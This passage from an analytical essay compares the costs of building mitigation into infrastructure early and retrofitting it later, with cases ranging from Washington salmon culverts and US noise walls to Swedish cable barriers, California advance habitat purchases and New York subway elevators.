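That loss has been very hard to measure. The tribes noted that in 1997 a state scientist told the legislature that repairing 177 culverts would produce 200,000 more adult salmon a year. When the tribes' own expert used a similar method to count lost fish, Martinez excluded the result as too speculative, partly because it ignored competition between species and other obstacles on the same streams. He later held that money could not adequately compensate the tribes, since salmon matter to their culture and religion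 as well as their income.

Other barriers on the same stream also limit what a retrofit achieves. A Seattle Times investigation, reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, found that for every barrier WSDOT fixes, nine others upstream and two downstream block fish at least partly. Surveyors visited 84 completed projects over a decade, and more than half of the surveys found no fish. WSDOT reports fish spawning above more than half of its recent projects. The surveys are brief and can miss fish that come later, so neither figure is strong evidence about the long run. In The Herald's *Tribes state fish passage projects knock down barriers for local efforts*, the Tulalip Tribes argue that the state's barriers are the most expensive ones on a stream, and that removing them makes it worthwhile for others to fix the rest.

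### Culverts that may wait for renewal

The injunction lets WSDOT delay replacing some culverts. If one of its culverts on the 2013 list has less than 200 meters of habitat above it, the department may leave it until the end of its useful life, or until a highway project reaches the site. The same applies to the culverts it defers under the 10% allowance. Culverts last 30 to 80 years, depending on their material and other factors, so some of these may stay in place for decades.

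Waiting until a crossing is due for renewal makes economic sense. The state has to buy a new one then anyway, so fish passage adds only the difference in cost between a narrow structure and a wide one, rather than the cost of a whole project. The harm in the meantime is small where little habitat lies upstream.

Culverts and highways are not always renewed on schedule. Old culverts sometimes collapse, and the state then has to replace them with ones that fish can pass through, typically within five years. WSDOT says these emergency replacements take money from its planned projects and usually open little habitat, and it expects more of them as the highways age. Large highway projects are also delayed. If a project that includes an important culvert is delayed past 2030, WSDOT has to open the same amount of habitat elsewhere, often by replacing several other culverts. It has also had to add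 216 newly identified barriers to its list since 2013.

### Crossings for animals

Crews can build a bridge for deer or mountain lions over a highway without digging up the road. Adding one later should therefore be easier than replacing a culvert, although crews still have to place foundations beside moving traffic and lift beams above it.

Several agencies have built wildlife crossings while widening or rebuilding a road. When WSDOT widened Interstate 90 east of Snoqualmie Pass, it included underpasses and a wildlife bridge that cost about $6 million. In Banff National Park, Parks Canada added fences, underpasses and overpasses as it widened the Trans-Canada Highway from two lanes to four, and it reports that collisions with wildlife fell by more than 80%. Colorado rebuilt part of State Highway 9 with two overpasses, five underpasses and fencing, and wildlife crashes there fell by about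 90%. Much of the reduction came from the fences, which keep animals off the road and lead them to the crossings.

The Wallis Annenberg Wildlife Crossing, northwest of Los Angeles, is the best-known example of a crossing over a freeway already in use. It spans ten lanes of Highway 101, which carry roughly 300,000 vehicles a day. Its estimated cost was about $90 million when work began in 2022 and later passed $100 million. Its main purpose is to reconnect mountain lions with potential mates across the freeway, so a count of collisions would miss most of the benefit. The crossing is also too new to have a collision record.

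The gap between $100 million and $6 million, a factor of 16 or more, can't be attributed to waiting alone. The California bridge is far larger, crosses more lanes and carries deep soil and native plants, and the project includes a second structure over a local road. Other wildlife bridges added to freeways already in use have cost much less. Utah built one over Interstate 80 in 2018 for about $5 million, and Colorado finished one across six lanes of Interstate 25 in 2025 for about $15 million. The width and setting of the road seem to affect the price of an overpass more than the timing of its construction does.

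Underpasses are probably different, since building one beneath an existing highway requires the same kind of excavation as a culvert. An agency that replaces a culvert with a bridge can sometimes add a dry strip beside the stream for land animals at little extra cost. WSDOT considers such additions project by project, because its fish program otherwise pays only for what the injunction requires.

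### Roads put underground

Boston opened an elevated six-lane highway, the Central Artery, through its downtown in 1959. Construction displaced about 20,000 people, and the highway separated the North End and the waterfront from the rest of the city. Between 1991 and 2007 the state replaced it with a tunnel along the same route. Traffic kept using the old road while crews dug underneath, so engineers first had to transfer the weight of the elevated highway to new supports. The project cost about $14.8 billion before interest, compared with an early estimate of under $3 billion.

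The $14.8 billion often cited as the price of burying a road late also paid for an extension of Interstate 90 to the airport through a new harbor tunnel, a large bridge over the Charles River, and an underground highway with eight to ten lanes in place of six. Planners who chose a tunnel in the 1950s would not have needed this extra capacity at the time. The incremental cost of burial is the difference between the cost of the tunnel and that of an equally large road above ground, which cannot be calculated from the total alone. Any division of the total would be partly arbitrary, because items such as interchanges and relocated utilities served both burial and expansion.

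In 2019 Washington State replaced an elevated section of Highway 99 on Seattle's waterfront with a tunnel. The tunnel has four lanes, two fewer than the old road, so new capacity can't explain its cost, which was somewhat under $3.9 billion, judging by a comparison in the Seattle Times investigation. But an earthquake had damaged the elevated road in 2001, and the state had to replace or remove it anyway, so the extra cost of building a tunnel must be less than the full amount.

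Capping a road is much cheaper if the road already lies below the surrounding streets. In 2012 Dallas opened Klyde Warren Park on a deck of about five acres over a downtown freeway, which cost roughly $110 million. The freeway's builders had put it in a trench decades earlier, which made the deck cheaper to add, whether or not they had planned for one. The deck covers only a few blocks, so its price is no guide to the cost of burying a whole highway. A trench also costs more to build than a road at ground level, and the open freeway still divides the neighborhoods on either side until someone pays for a deck.

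## Highway features that were cheap to add later: noise walls, median barriers and rumble strips

Noise walls allow a better price comparison than culverts. American states have built thousands of them, some as part of a highway project and some long afterwards, and have reported what most of them cost. Federal rules require each state to keep an inventory of its noise measures, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Summary of Noise Barriers Constructed by December 31, 2022* (2023) describes a national list that goes back to 1963.

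Most walls on the list are one of two types. States build Type I walls as part of a project that creates a new highway, adds through lanes to an existing one, or significantly changes its route or height, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Summary of Noise Barriers Constructed by December 31, 2010* (2012). Type II walls are retrofits beside existing highways. No federal rule requires states to build them, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Highway Noise Barrier Construction*, and federal money is mostly limited to land that people had built on before any highway existed.

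### What a late noise wall costs

The dataset from the Federal Highway Administration gives costs in 2022 dollars. States spent $7.90 billion on 216.5 million square feet of Type I walls, or $36.50 per square foot. They spent $1.67 billion on 41.5 million square feet of Type II walls, or $40.29. A retrofit therefore cost about 10% more, whereas the rough calculation for culverts put the late price at four to six times the early one. (The New Hope wall cost about $46 per square foot, including the work on trees, guard rail and utilities.)

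The state figures vary much more. The Federal Highway Administration's *Noise Barrier Graphs* (2023) give totals for all walls in each state, so subtracting the Type II walls leaves a price for everything else, most of which is Type I. These are the seven states with the largest areas of Type II wall:

| State | Type II walls, per square foot | All other walls, per square foot | Extra cost of Type II |
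|---|---|---|---|
| California | $33.21 | $35.44 | −6% |
| Maryland | $57.13 | $31.52 | +81% |
| Ohio | $27.86 | $29.01 | −4% |
| New Jersey | $47.81 | $47.16 | +1% |
| Michigan | $55.93 | $39.59 | +41% |
| Connecticut | $27.07 | $21.55 | +26% |
| New York | $51.59 | $56.56 | −9% |

Retrofits were slightly cheaper in three of the seven states. Nationally, retrofit (Type II) walls cost 14% more than all other walls, but the difference falls to 6% when Maryland is excluded. Maryland's retrofits may cost more partly because they are taller, averaging 19 feet against 14 feet nationally, and taller walls need stronger posts and deeper foundations.

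Small differences in this table don't mean much, because the records have changed. Repeating the calculation with two older Federal Highway Administration tables, *Type II Noise Barrier Construction by State by Total Barrier Area* (2012) and *Noise Barrier Construction By State Through 2010* (2012), makes California's retrofits 43% more expensive than its other walls instead of 6% cheaper. Minnesota had 3.1 million square feet of Type II wall in the older table and has none in the newer one.

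Type I is also an imperfect measure of the "early" price. It includes walls on rebuilt roads, so crews put up many of them beside traffic, as they would a retrofit. A wall on a new highway may cost less than $36.50, but the list doesn't separate the two cases. Other gaps make Type I look too cheap. In a design-build contract, one company designs and builds the whole project, often without a separate price for the wall, and some states say they have trouble determining its cost. Part of the expense of clearing the ground or closing lanes may be counted under the rest of the project. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the list also contains 8.7 million square feet of wall with no reported cost, nearly all of it outside Type II.

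The dataset is a better source for the shares of spending than the summary page, which gives them as "seventy-one (73%)" for Type I and "nineteen percent (15%)" for Type II. The numerals match the dataset, and the words may be left over from an earlier edition.

The data have so many defects that the true extra cost of building a wall late could easily be zero or 30%. It is unlikely to come close to the extra cost of adding a culvert late, since even in Maryland a late wall cost less than twice as much as the others. Building a wall early also carries a risk, because the state may have to move it if it later widens the road. States have reported demolishing and replacing about 1.6 million square feet of noise wall, roughly half a percent of what they have built.

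This applies only to walls. A designer can also reduce noise by moving the road, but no state has documented what that costs or achieves. Retrofits have also become less common: they make up 14% of total wall area but only about 5% of what states built from 2020 to 2022, according to the Federal Highway Administration.

### Sweden's cable barriers

In the 1990s Sweden had about 3,700 kilometers of two-lane road that was 13 meters wide, with broad paved shoulders. Almost 100 people died on these roads every year (Carlsson, 2009, *Evaluation of 2+1-roads with cable barriers*). Drivers were mostly killed or injured when they ran off the road or hit an oncoming car. The road administration tried wider lanes on about 800 kilometers, without much success.

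In 1998 it began turning these roads into "2+1" roads. A 2+1 road has one lane in each direction and a middle lane that changes direction every kilometer or two, so that drivers on each side take turns overtaking. A cable barrier separates the two directions. Berdica, Bergh and Carlsson explain in *2+1 Roads with Cable Barriers* how this fits within the existing 13 meters. The median takes 1.5 meters, the lanes are a little narrower, and the shoulders lose most of their width. The old shoulders had left room for the barrier, though probably nobody had planned them for that purpose.

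Löfqvist (2019), in *Road safety measures on Swedish roads*, puts the cost of converting an ordinary wide road at £325,000 to £500,000 per kilometer if the road is already in good condition. Wengelin (2011) gave a lower range of €200,000 to €300,000. Upkeep rises by about £1,500 per kilometer a year, which at a 5% discount rate has a present value of only £30,000 even if it continues forever. Upkeep rises partly because cars on a 2+1 road all follow the same track and wear ruts in it. The Swedish Transport Administration's manual *Vägtyper, korsningar och förbättringsåtgärder* (2022) assumes that maintaining the surface costs 50% more.

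The same manual gives an example of the more expensive alternative, widening a 12- to 13-meter road to four lanes. The forecast cost was 136 million kronor for 13.3 kilometers, or about 10 million kronor (very roughly £800,000) per kilometer. The forecast also covered several kilometers of bicycle path and farm road. A new motorway would cost even more because it needs extra land and a bridge or underpass at every crossing.

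### What happened to deaths

Berdica and colleagues examined every accident up to July 2003 on 25 converted roads, with a total length of 380 kilometers. All were semi-motorways, which are two-lane expressways without level crossings or pedestrians. They compared the results with the number of casualties that the road administration's prediction model gave for unconverted roads with the same traffic and speed limits:

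| Outcome | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All injuries, including deaths | 369 | 346 |
| Deaths and severe injuries | 110.6 | 54 |
| Deaths | 28.3 | 2 |

Deaths fell by 93%, but Berdica and colleagues did not expect such a large reduction to last. They estimated that in the long term deaths would fall by 65% to 75%, and deaths and severe injuries together by 40% to 55%. The reduction also can't be attributed entirely to the barrier, because crews had resurfaced most of the roads and cleared trees and other solid objects from the roadside. The reduction in deaths and severe injuries was 46%, instead of 51%, when measured against roads with similar roadsides.

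Comparing the roads with a model, rather than simply counting accidents before and after, avoids crediting the barrier with improvements that would have happened anyway. According to Trafikverket's *Median Barriers*, the first barrier went onto a stretch with a large number of fatal accidents. Some stretches have a bad record partly through bad luck, and their numbers tend to improve afterwards even if nothing is done, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

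Later evaluations support the main result. *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median*, a case study by iRAP, a charity that rates the safety of roads, reproduces Carlsson's final results. On ordinary wide roads with a 90 km/h limit, deaths and serious injuries per kilometer driven were 63% below the normal rate after conversion. On roads with a painted 2+1 layout and no barrier, they were 31% below it, which suggests that the barrier accounts for a good part of the effect. On converted roads widened to four lanes, they were 59% below it, so the extra width doesn't seem to have made those roads safer. A 2016 study by Vadeby, also summarized by iRAP, found that deaths and serious injuries fell by 50% after conversion. Correcting for regression to the mean made little difference.

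A motorway is still safer, with a rate of deaths and severe injuries 27% below that of the converted roads, according to Berdica and colleagues. *An Empirical Bayes before-after evaluation of road safety effects* (Elvik et al., 2017) found that replacing a two-lane road with a motorway in Norway cut deaths and serious injuries by 75%. An analyst comparing the two designs would have to count the remaining casualties on the 2+1 road as part of its cost.

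The conversion has side effects too. On the nine roads with complete records, the overall accident rate was about 45% higher than on ordinary semi-motorways, mostly because cars now hit the cable. At the average traffic level, cars hit it about twice per kilometer each year, usually without injuring anyone. Breakdowns also disrupt traffic more where there is only one lane. On one road near Västerås, 66% of rescues on single-lane stretches caused a blockage or a queue, compared with 15% on two-lane stretches.

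By 2016 Sweden had converted about 2,900 kilometers, and Löfqvist estimates that this saves around 50 lives a year. At Löfqvist's prices the whole program would have cost between £0.9 billion and £1.4 billion. Over 20 years that is roughly £1 million for each life saved, not counting interest, upkeep or the injuries avoided. The barriers were worth adding late at that price, but the figures don't include what a barrier would have added to the price of a new road, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio of late to early cost like the one for noise walls.

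Narrower roads have no room for a barrier unless they are widened. Sweden has used rumble strips on many of these roads. They are rows of machine-cut grooves in the pavement that alert drivers drifting out of their lane by shaking the car and making a noise. They need no foundations or extra width. Löfqvist reports about 5,000 kilometers of them along center lines, with up to 15% fewer accidents. The effect is much smaller than a barrier's because rumble strips can't stop a car.

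### Buying only where the harm appears

Noise walls, median barriers and rumble strips are add-ons, which keeps their prices down. Waiting also saves the owner money, because the owner can see where harm occurs and treat only those places.

Suppose an agency is building 100 stretches of road, and only ten will turn out to need a barrier. A barrier costs $1 million per stretch if built at the start and $3 million if added later. Building barriers everywhere at the start costs $100 million, while adding them later to the ten stretches that need them costs $30 million. Ignoring discounting, waiting is cheaper as long as fewer than one in three stretches needs a barrier.

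But the agency finds the ten dangerous stretches by waiting for people to die on them, so those deaths belong in the calculation as interim harm. Suppose the agency values preventing a death at $10 million, and a barrier prevents 70% of deaths, in line with the Swedish estimate. If one person dies on each of the ten stretches before the agency acts, the preventable harm is 10 × 0.7 × $10 million, or $70 million. Adding the $30 million for the retrofits brings the cost of waiting to $100 million, the same as building barriers everywhere. With two deaths on each stretch, the cost of waiting rises to $170 million, making it the worse choice.

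But an agency doesn't have to wait for a death on every stretch. If it realizes after three deaths that all ten stretches have the same dangerous layout, it can treat them together. The interim harm is then $21 million and the total $51 million, about half the cost of building barriers everywhere. Counting severe injuries as well as deaths would reveal a pattern sooner, since the Swedish predictions had nearly four deaths and severe injuries combined for every death.

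Learning from other stretches is also more reliable, because a single stretch rarely has enough crashes to judge it by. In the mid-1990s, about 60 people a year died in head-on crashes on some 4,000 kilometers of wide Swedish road, or one death every six or seven years on an average ten-kilometer stretch. If the deaths occur at random, an average stretch has a 47% chance of having none in five years. iRAP therefore warns that a place's recent record is a poor guide to its long-term risk where crashes are few. PIARC, the World Road Association, suggests treating whole corridors or networks when severe crashes are scattered.

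Sweden did roughly this, choosing where to put barriers by type of road instead of from a list of accident sites. The wide roads carried about a quarter of the traffic on the main network and had about a quarter of the deaths, so they were not especially dangerous for each driver. But they made up only 14% of the network's length, so a kilometer of barrier there protected far more people than it would have elsewhere.

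Sweden could probably have added these barriers much sooner. Two researchers, Näätänen and Summala, recommended the design in 1973, 25 years before the first barrier went up. Engineers still had reasonable doubts about whether the public would accept it and whether they could keep such a road clear of snow and breakdowns, but the pilot road north of Gävle was giving very promising results after 18 months. If the barriers had saved 50 lives a year throughout the 25-year delay, as they do today, they would have prevented about 1,250 deaths. That figure is crude and may well be too high, since there was less traffic in the 1970s and no program could have converted every road at once. But finding out whether the barrier worked took only a small part of the delay, so an analyst who counts the learning as a benefit of waiting should also count the deaths over the whole 25 years.

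## What it costs to require mitigation before a highway is built

An earlier rule requiring cable barriers might have saved many lives in Sweden. But a rule that applies before construction makes every road it covers more expensive, including roads that would have done little harm without it. Evidence on how much it adds is patchy, because the best data on total highway costs don't separate out mitigation, and the most detailed accounts of mitigation cover a few dozen projects in one state.

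### The rising price of an Interstate mile

In 1956, Congress began paying for most of the Interstate Highway System, the American network of long-distance freeways. States built the roads to federal standards, so a mile built in 1985 should have been similar to one built in 1960. But Brooks and Liscow (2023), in *Infrastructure Costs*, found that inflation-adjusted spending per new mile more than tripled from the 1960s to the 1980s.

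According to Brooks and Liscow's 2021 draft, a mile of new Interstate cost $8.5 million in 1958–1963 and about $16 million more by the mid-1980s, in 2016 dollars. They digitized federal records of each state's annual spending on new Interstates, including land and engineering but not repairs, and matched it to the miles that opened. Because states pay for a road before it opens, Brooks and Liscow matched the miles opened each year to 45% of that year's spending, 38% of the previous year's and 17% of the year before that.

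The rise in cost per mile hardly changed when Brooks and Liscow adjusted for slope, water, population density and fixed differences between states, so building the easy miles first doesn't seem to explain much of it. Wages and the prices of materials rose far too little to explain it. Land can't account for much either, because land and preliminary engineering together never took more than 28% of a year's spending. States must have been putting more labor and material into each mile.

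Brooks and Liscow then calculated how much highway costs would have risen after 1970 if the earlier relationship between those costs, income and house prices had stayed the same as people grew richer. This accounts for 53% of the increase. The exact share deserves little weight, because an earlier draft put it much higher. Brookings' *How high are infrastructure costs?*, a summary of that 2019 draft, reported that income and house prices explained the rise "nearly completely".

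Brooks and Liscow suggest that part of the rest is explained by "citizen voice", the greater power Americans gained around 1970 to influence public projects. A 1970 law, the National Environmental Policy Act, required environmental reviews, and a Supreme Court ruling a year later made it easier to sue government agencies. The growth in court cases about land use accounts for 38% of the cost increase in their main analysis, though they put it at about a quarter in the draft's introduction. This share overlaps with those of the other two factors, and all three together account for 65%. Brooks and Liscow call this part of their argument speculative.

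Michigan built one leg of Interstate 696 in suburban Detroit in the 1960s with little opposition. The next leg threatened to split a largely Jewish community, and residents fought it for decades, partly in court. The state agreed to run the whole leg below ground level, build three 700-foot plazas over it, add noise walls and footpaths, and hire a rabbi as a consultant. It built that leg in the 1980s at three times the cost of the first.

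The study does not isolate the cost of mitigation. The increase also includes ramps, bridges and anything else states chose to buy, and Brooks and Liscow had no record of how many lanes each mile had when it opened. They also can't tell whether the money was well spent. Lawsuits may have made states pay for damage that people living near the highways had previously borne, in which case the 1960 figures understate the full cost of those roads. Or the money may have gone to whoever complained most effectively. States had little reason to resist, since the federal government paid 90% of the cost.

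### How much of a project's budget goes to mitigation

WSDOT has tried to measure the cost of mitigation directly. Its *Project Environmental Mitigation Costs* (2013) is the fourth report in a series that covers 46 projects, although one job on State Route 270 seems to appear twice. The department mostly counts incremental costs. If a simple culvert would carry a ten-foot stream but a permit requires a 50-foot bridge, it counts the difference in cost. It then adds the cost of land bought for mitigation and a share of tax, design and administration.

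| Edition | Projects | Lowest and highest share of project cost | Mitigation as a share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 14 | 2% to 34% | 19% |
| 2006 | 7 | 1% to 24% | 17% |
| 2009 | 14 | 5% to 35% | 16% |
| 2013 | 11 | 1% to 45% | 13% |

The last column comes from adding up the individual projects, because the totals printed in the 2013 edition do not match its entries. The apparent decline probably means little, since WSDOT chose a different mix of projects each time. Across all four editions, the share is about 17%. *Efficiencies in the Construction and Operation of State Transportation Projects* (Hodgins, Calder and colleagues, 2014), a review for the state legislature, put it at 16%, probably from many of the same cases.

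Mitigation costs depend so much on a road's setting that an average is a poor guide. For a new passing lane in the mountains, mitigation took up 4.5% of the budget, all of it for stormwater. On State Route 9, where crews widened a road with forested wetlands on both sides, the share was 45%. The largest item was $4.5 million for wetlands, mostly for retaining walls that kept the wider road from spreading into them.

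Other states appear to spend less. *The Business Case for Advance Mitigation in California* (Sciara, Stryjewski and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of selected transportation departments that found an average of 7.5% and a range of 2% to 12%. The survey left out land, but that explains only part of the gap, because land and similar payments made up about a fifth of mitigation spending in Washington's 2013 cases. Few states could check the figure against their own records. *FHWA files environmental costs report with House Appropriations Committee*, in Roads & Bridges, named only four states, including Washington, with experience of extensive environmental cost tracking.

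Washington's shares allow a rough check on the Interstate figures. If mitigation had accounted for 17% of the $24.5 million cost of a mile, it would have cost about $4 million, or a quarter of the increase since the early 1960s. At State Route 9's 45%, it would have cost $11 million, or about two-thirds of the increase. The comparison mixes decades and types of road. It also leaves out some of the cost of early rules, because WSDOT may not count the expense of routing a road around a marsh as mitigation. Still, the items WSDOT counts were probably not the main reason Interstates became so expensive.

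### Buying habitat before anyone designs the road

When a road destroys habitat, American law often requires the agency building it to protect or restore habitat somewhere else. Agencies usually arrange this late and for one project at a time. In advance mitigation, an agency estimates the damage that several future roads will do and secures land or credits before designing them. A credit is a unit of habitat sold by a mitigation bank, usually a private business that conserves or restores land for this purpose. The timing can change how much this compensation costs, even though the road itself stays the same.

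An early buyer of mitigation land may pay less, and can buy one large site instead of many small ones. Regulators may also require less replacement land. If a new wetland is still immature when the road destroys the old one, wildlife lacks that habitat until the new one matures, and regulators may require three acres for each acre lost instead of one.

Planners of an interchange in San Bernardino, California, discovered late that the project would affect kangaroo rats, so the local transportation agency hurriedly bought other habitat to avoid delaying construction. It paid nearly $280,000 an acre, while land in neighboring regions commonly cost $38,000 an acre. At those prices, ignoring interest, buying early would have been worthwhile if the chance of needing the land was above about 14%. The true threshold may be lower, because an agency can resell land it doesn't need. But nobody had predicted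 that the project would affect the rats, and buying the wrong habitat early would not have helped.

The best-known saving by the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) was unplanned. In 1979 it bought land at Beach Lake for road projects, then later decided the land was no longer needed. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), an employee persuaded the department not to sell, and the land later met the mitigation requirements of 49 projects in 14 counties. Sciara and colleagues estimate that this saved $25.1 million, based on the rise in land prices.

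Land prices can also fall, so buying early can lose money. Sciara and colleagues calculated that an agency buying 150 acres in 1989, for use from 1999 to 2013, would have saved $21 million to $39 million, depending on the measure of inflation. An agency buying about the same amount at the 2005 peak, for use over the next eight years, would have lost $26 million to $47 million. San Diego's regional planning agency happened to buy land for one highway during the slump of 2008 and 2009, and saved an estimated $10 million to $29 million. However, its program also committed it to improving habitat beyond what the law required, which cost $20.8 million along the same highway.

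Advance mitigation might also shorten delays. Sciara and colleagues estimated that it would save 1.3 months per project for 885 major projects in California, and their journal article, *Mitigating environmental impacts in advance*, gives a range of 1.3 to 5.0 months. These figures are projections rather than observed savings. The lower one comes from applying national averages for environmental delay to California's projects and assuming that advance mitigation would make delays 10% less frequent and 10% shorter.

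Sciara and colleagues call the evidence on cost "piecemeal and anecdotal". Agencies seldom record mitigation separately from other environmental work, and many published savings are estimates by the agencies' own staff. Nobody can know what the same projects would have cost without the program. Nearly every report is favorable, which Sciara and colleagues take as a sign that the savings are real, though of unknown size. Another possible explanation is that agencies don't write reports about disappointing programs.

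They advised California to run a pilot with careful accounts. In 2017 the state created a permanent program, which received $120 million in four installments. By June 2025 it had spent only $3.2 million on mitigation and still had $132 million in its account, according to Caltrans' *2025 Annual Report to the California Transportation Commission* (2025). It had bought 7.38 credits, each worth an acre, and 7.18 of them were still available. Two road projects used credits that year, saving a net $36,497. Caltrans has approved about 82% of the money for particular purchases, so the program may soon grow, but after eight years it has produced almost no evidence about whether buying mitigation early saves money.

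### Before design, during design or after the contract

An agency that sets its requirements before design can still choose a different route, and it can look for land to buy without facing a construction deadline. But it doesn't yet know exactly where the road will go or what lives there.

During design, surveys replace many of the forecasts, and engineers can estimate the cost of a requirement before the agency commits to it. Changes at this stage mostly cause delays. In a survey of state transportation departments cited by Sciara and colleagues, complicated technical studies delayed 35% of projects, typically by 10.5 months, and alternatives that came up late delayed 19%, typically by eight months. An agency that has to redesign a road before construction wastes at most a small part of its budget. Hodgins and colleagues found that planning, design, permits and environmental review together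 took 10% of Washington's highway spending, while construction took 84%.

After an agency signs a construction contract, it can add a requirement only by negotiating with a contractor who no longer has any competitors. Over ten years, Washington's final payments were 8% above the original contract sums, and 17% above them on the six contracts worth more than $100 million. Those figures overstate the price of late requirements because they also cover design errors, unforeseen conditions and changes in the cost of materials. One bridge project accounted for $190 million of the $484 million difference. Brooks and Liscow cite a study of California paving contracts in which the prospect of renegotiation added 7% to 15% to costs. If bidders raise their prices because they expect changes, a state that often changes its contracts may pay extra even on those it leaves unchanged. Nuclear builders had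 a much worse version of this problem when regulators changed the rules during construction.

The design stage therefore looks like the best time for most measures that depend on the site, since waiting until then keeps most of the option value and puts little construction money at risk. Choosing the route and buying land are exceptions, because an agency that leaves either until the drawings are well advanced may find that the good options are gone.

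### Early rules that miss their target

An early rule can fail if the forecast behind it is wrong. Caltrans bought its 7.38 credits for aquatic habitat in three particular areas. Those credits may be useless if its future roads damage other types of habitat or other areas.

A rule can also protect the wrong thing. Highway agencies must avoid damaging wetlands where they can, and may pay to compensate only for the damage that remains. WSDOT spent $4.5 million on wetlands at State Route 9, mainly to avoid damage. On another project in the same study, it paid about $120,000 for credits to offset 0.37 acres of damage. At that price, $4.5 million would have offset about 14 acres. WSDOT does not report how much wetland the work at State Route 9 saved, and acreage alone would not show whether the money was well spent. If the work saved two acres of ordinary marsh, the money could probably have done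 more good elsewhere, even allowing for higher prices near State Route 9. If it saved old forested wetland that nobody can recreate, it may have been a bargain.

Rules that require a specific device have a similar weakness. For example, a rule requiring the fish ladders of the 1970s and 1980s would have done little for young fish. Washington's old law against blocking streams was better in this respect because it specified the result that mattered, but for decades the state kept building culverts that blocked fish.

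## Evidence from buildings, stations and power plants

Building codes also require mitigation before construction, and they cover far more projects than any highway rule. Some of the best-known figures in favor of acting early come from them. Parking garages and power plants provide better evidence on prices, because engineers have estimated the cost of the same measure in both new and existing structures.

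### Disaster protection

The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) gives the savings for each dollar spent on protecting American buildings from natural disasters:

| Hazard | Adopting current codes | Building above code | Retrofitting private buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flooding | 6:1 | 5:1 | 6:1 |
| Hurricane surge | n/a | 7:1 | n/a |
| Wind | 10:1 | 5:1 | 6:1 |
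| Earthquake | 12:1 | 4:1 | 13:1 |
| Wildfire | n/a | 4:1 | 2:1 |
| All hazards | 11:1 | 4:1 | 4:1 |

These ratios come from models. *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), by the National Institute of Building Sciences, describes how researchers estimated how often disasters of each strength would hit each area, how badly they would damage buildings there, and how much of that damage the protection would prevent on average. The savings include avoided repairs, temporary housing, lost business, injuries and deaths. The costs cover construction and long-term maintenance. The institute says that the International Code Council, which publishes the codes, helped pay for earlier editions of the report.

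The first column compares a year's new buildings under the 2018 codes with the same buildings under the rules of about 1990. The newer rules add only about 1% to construction costs. The second column starts from the 2015 codes, so it measures the return on further spending after builders have already taken the most effective steps. That probably explains much of the drop from 11:1 to 4:1.

The overall ratio is also much higher for codes than for retrofits, mostly because the two cover different mixes of hazards. Wildfire accounts for $240 billion of the $520 billion in retrofits and doesn't appear in the first column. Without it, the retrofit ratio rises to about 6:1. Flooding then makes up 82% of the remaining retrofit spending but only 7% of code spending. If retrofit spending had the same mix of hazards as code spending, its ratio would be about 9:1, not far below the 11:1 for codes.

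In the earthquake row, retrofits have a slightly higher ratio than codes, but the two ratios cover different work. Codes have made a typical new building on the West Coast about 1.5 times as strong and stiff as it would have been in the late 1980s. The retrofits include strengthening weak ground floors in wood-frame housing, at 12:1, and strapping water heaters to the frame of the house, at 24:1, because loose heaters start fires. A strap costs $10 to $20 and takes an hour or two to fit. The institute lists as an open question what to do about thousands of vulnerable concrete and steel-frame buildings, so the retrofit ratio excludes some of the most difficult work.

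The retrofit figures also tend to cover places where the work would be worth its cost. The wind estimate, for example, covers houses where strengthening would be most cost-effective. The ratios can also depend heavily on the assumed price of the work. The wildfire figure of 2:1 assumes that protecting a house costs $72,000. At $16,000, which the institute also considers realistic, the ratio would be 8:1.

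Benefit-cost ratios don't directly show how much more a late measure costs than an early one. The flood figures come closest, because both columns include raising houses. Building a new house one foot higher than the old rules required saves $6 for each dollar spent, while raising an existing house saves $2. If the existing house gains at least as much protection as the new one, raising it must cost at least three times as much. Many old houses stand lower, so the existing house may well gain more protection, which would make the cost ratio even higher.

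### Elevators in old subway stations

Most of New York's subway opened before 1940, without elevators. Washington's Metro, which opened in 1976, has them at every station. TransitCenter (2017), a research and advocacy group, called New York's the least accessible major subway in the country for people who can't use stairs. More than 150 of the city's nearly 500 stations are now accessible, according to the MTA, which runs them.

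In 2019 the MTA planned to spend $5.5 billion on elevators at 70 stations, or about $78 million per station. The agency's head of construction said the elevator itself accounts for only about 20% of the cost (City & State New York, 2019). The rest includes utility work and payments for street-level space.

The price of the same elevators in a new station is hard to find because they are part of a much larger contract. But the 20% figure gives a rough upper limit on how much more it costs to add them later. If including elevators in the original design avoided every other expense, adding them later would cost five times as much. The true ratio is probably lower, because a new station would still need shafts and power for its elevators.

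The MTA's *Station accessibility projects* lists just over $5 billion in the current budget to make 67 stations accessible, or about $75 million each, and nearly $600 million to modernize 78 existing elevators, or less than $8 million each. Even modernizing three elevators at one station would cost only about $23 million. The difference suggests that fitting the first elevators into a station costs far more than the machinery. Empty shafts in the original stations would have been a valuable provision, though the builders had little reason to expect that anyone would want them.

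New York's figures also reflect high local prices. Pedestrian Observations' *Construction Costs* (2019), a blog post comparing eight cities, put the average under the previous plan at $39 million per station, about half the later figure of $78 million. City & State New York found that the city's costs stood out against those elsewhere in the United States and abroad. High local prices would also make a new station there more expensive, so retrofitting can't explain the whole $78 million.

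In the meantime, the harm falls mostly on people who can't use the trains. It also costs the MTA money, because the agency runs a separate car and van service for them at about $70 a ride, according to TransitCenter. At a 5% discount rate, spending $75 million on elevators at one station is equivalent to spending $3.75 million a year forever. Ignoring upkeep, the elevators would have to replace about 150 of those rides a day to pay for themselves through lower spending on that service. Few stations may reach that number, but the calculation leaves out people who now stay at home, as well as passengers with strollers or luggage.

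The MTA has also missed chances to add elevators during other work. Planetizen's *$5.5 Billion Plan for More Elevators in the N.Y.C. Subway* (2019) reports that the agency spent more than $800 million renovating over two dozen stations, which got new tiles and LED lighting but no elevators. In 2019 a federal judge ruled against the agency. The US attorney in Manhattan said the decision requires the MTA to install an elevator whenever a renovation affects a station's usability, whatever the cost, unless this is technically infeasible (quoted in Second Avenue Sagas' *MTA must install elevators during all station renovations unless technically infeasible*, 2019). This rule could also tempt the agency to put off renovations.

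### Conduit for electric cars

Drivers usually charge an electric car at home from a 240-volt circuit, like the one for a clothes dryer. The US Department of Energy calls a parking space "EV-capable" if the builder has left spare capacity in the electrical panel and run an empty conduit to the space. An EV-capable space is a clear case of provision. An "EV-ready" space also has the wiring and an outlet.

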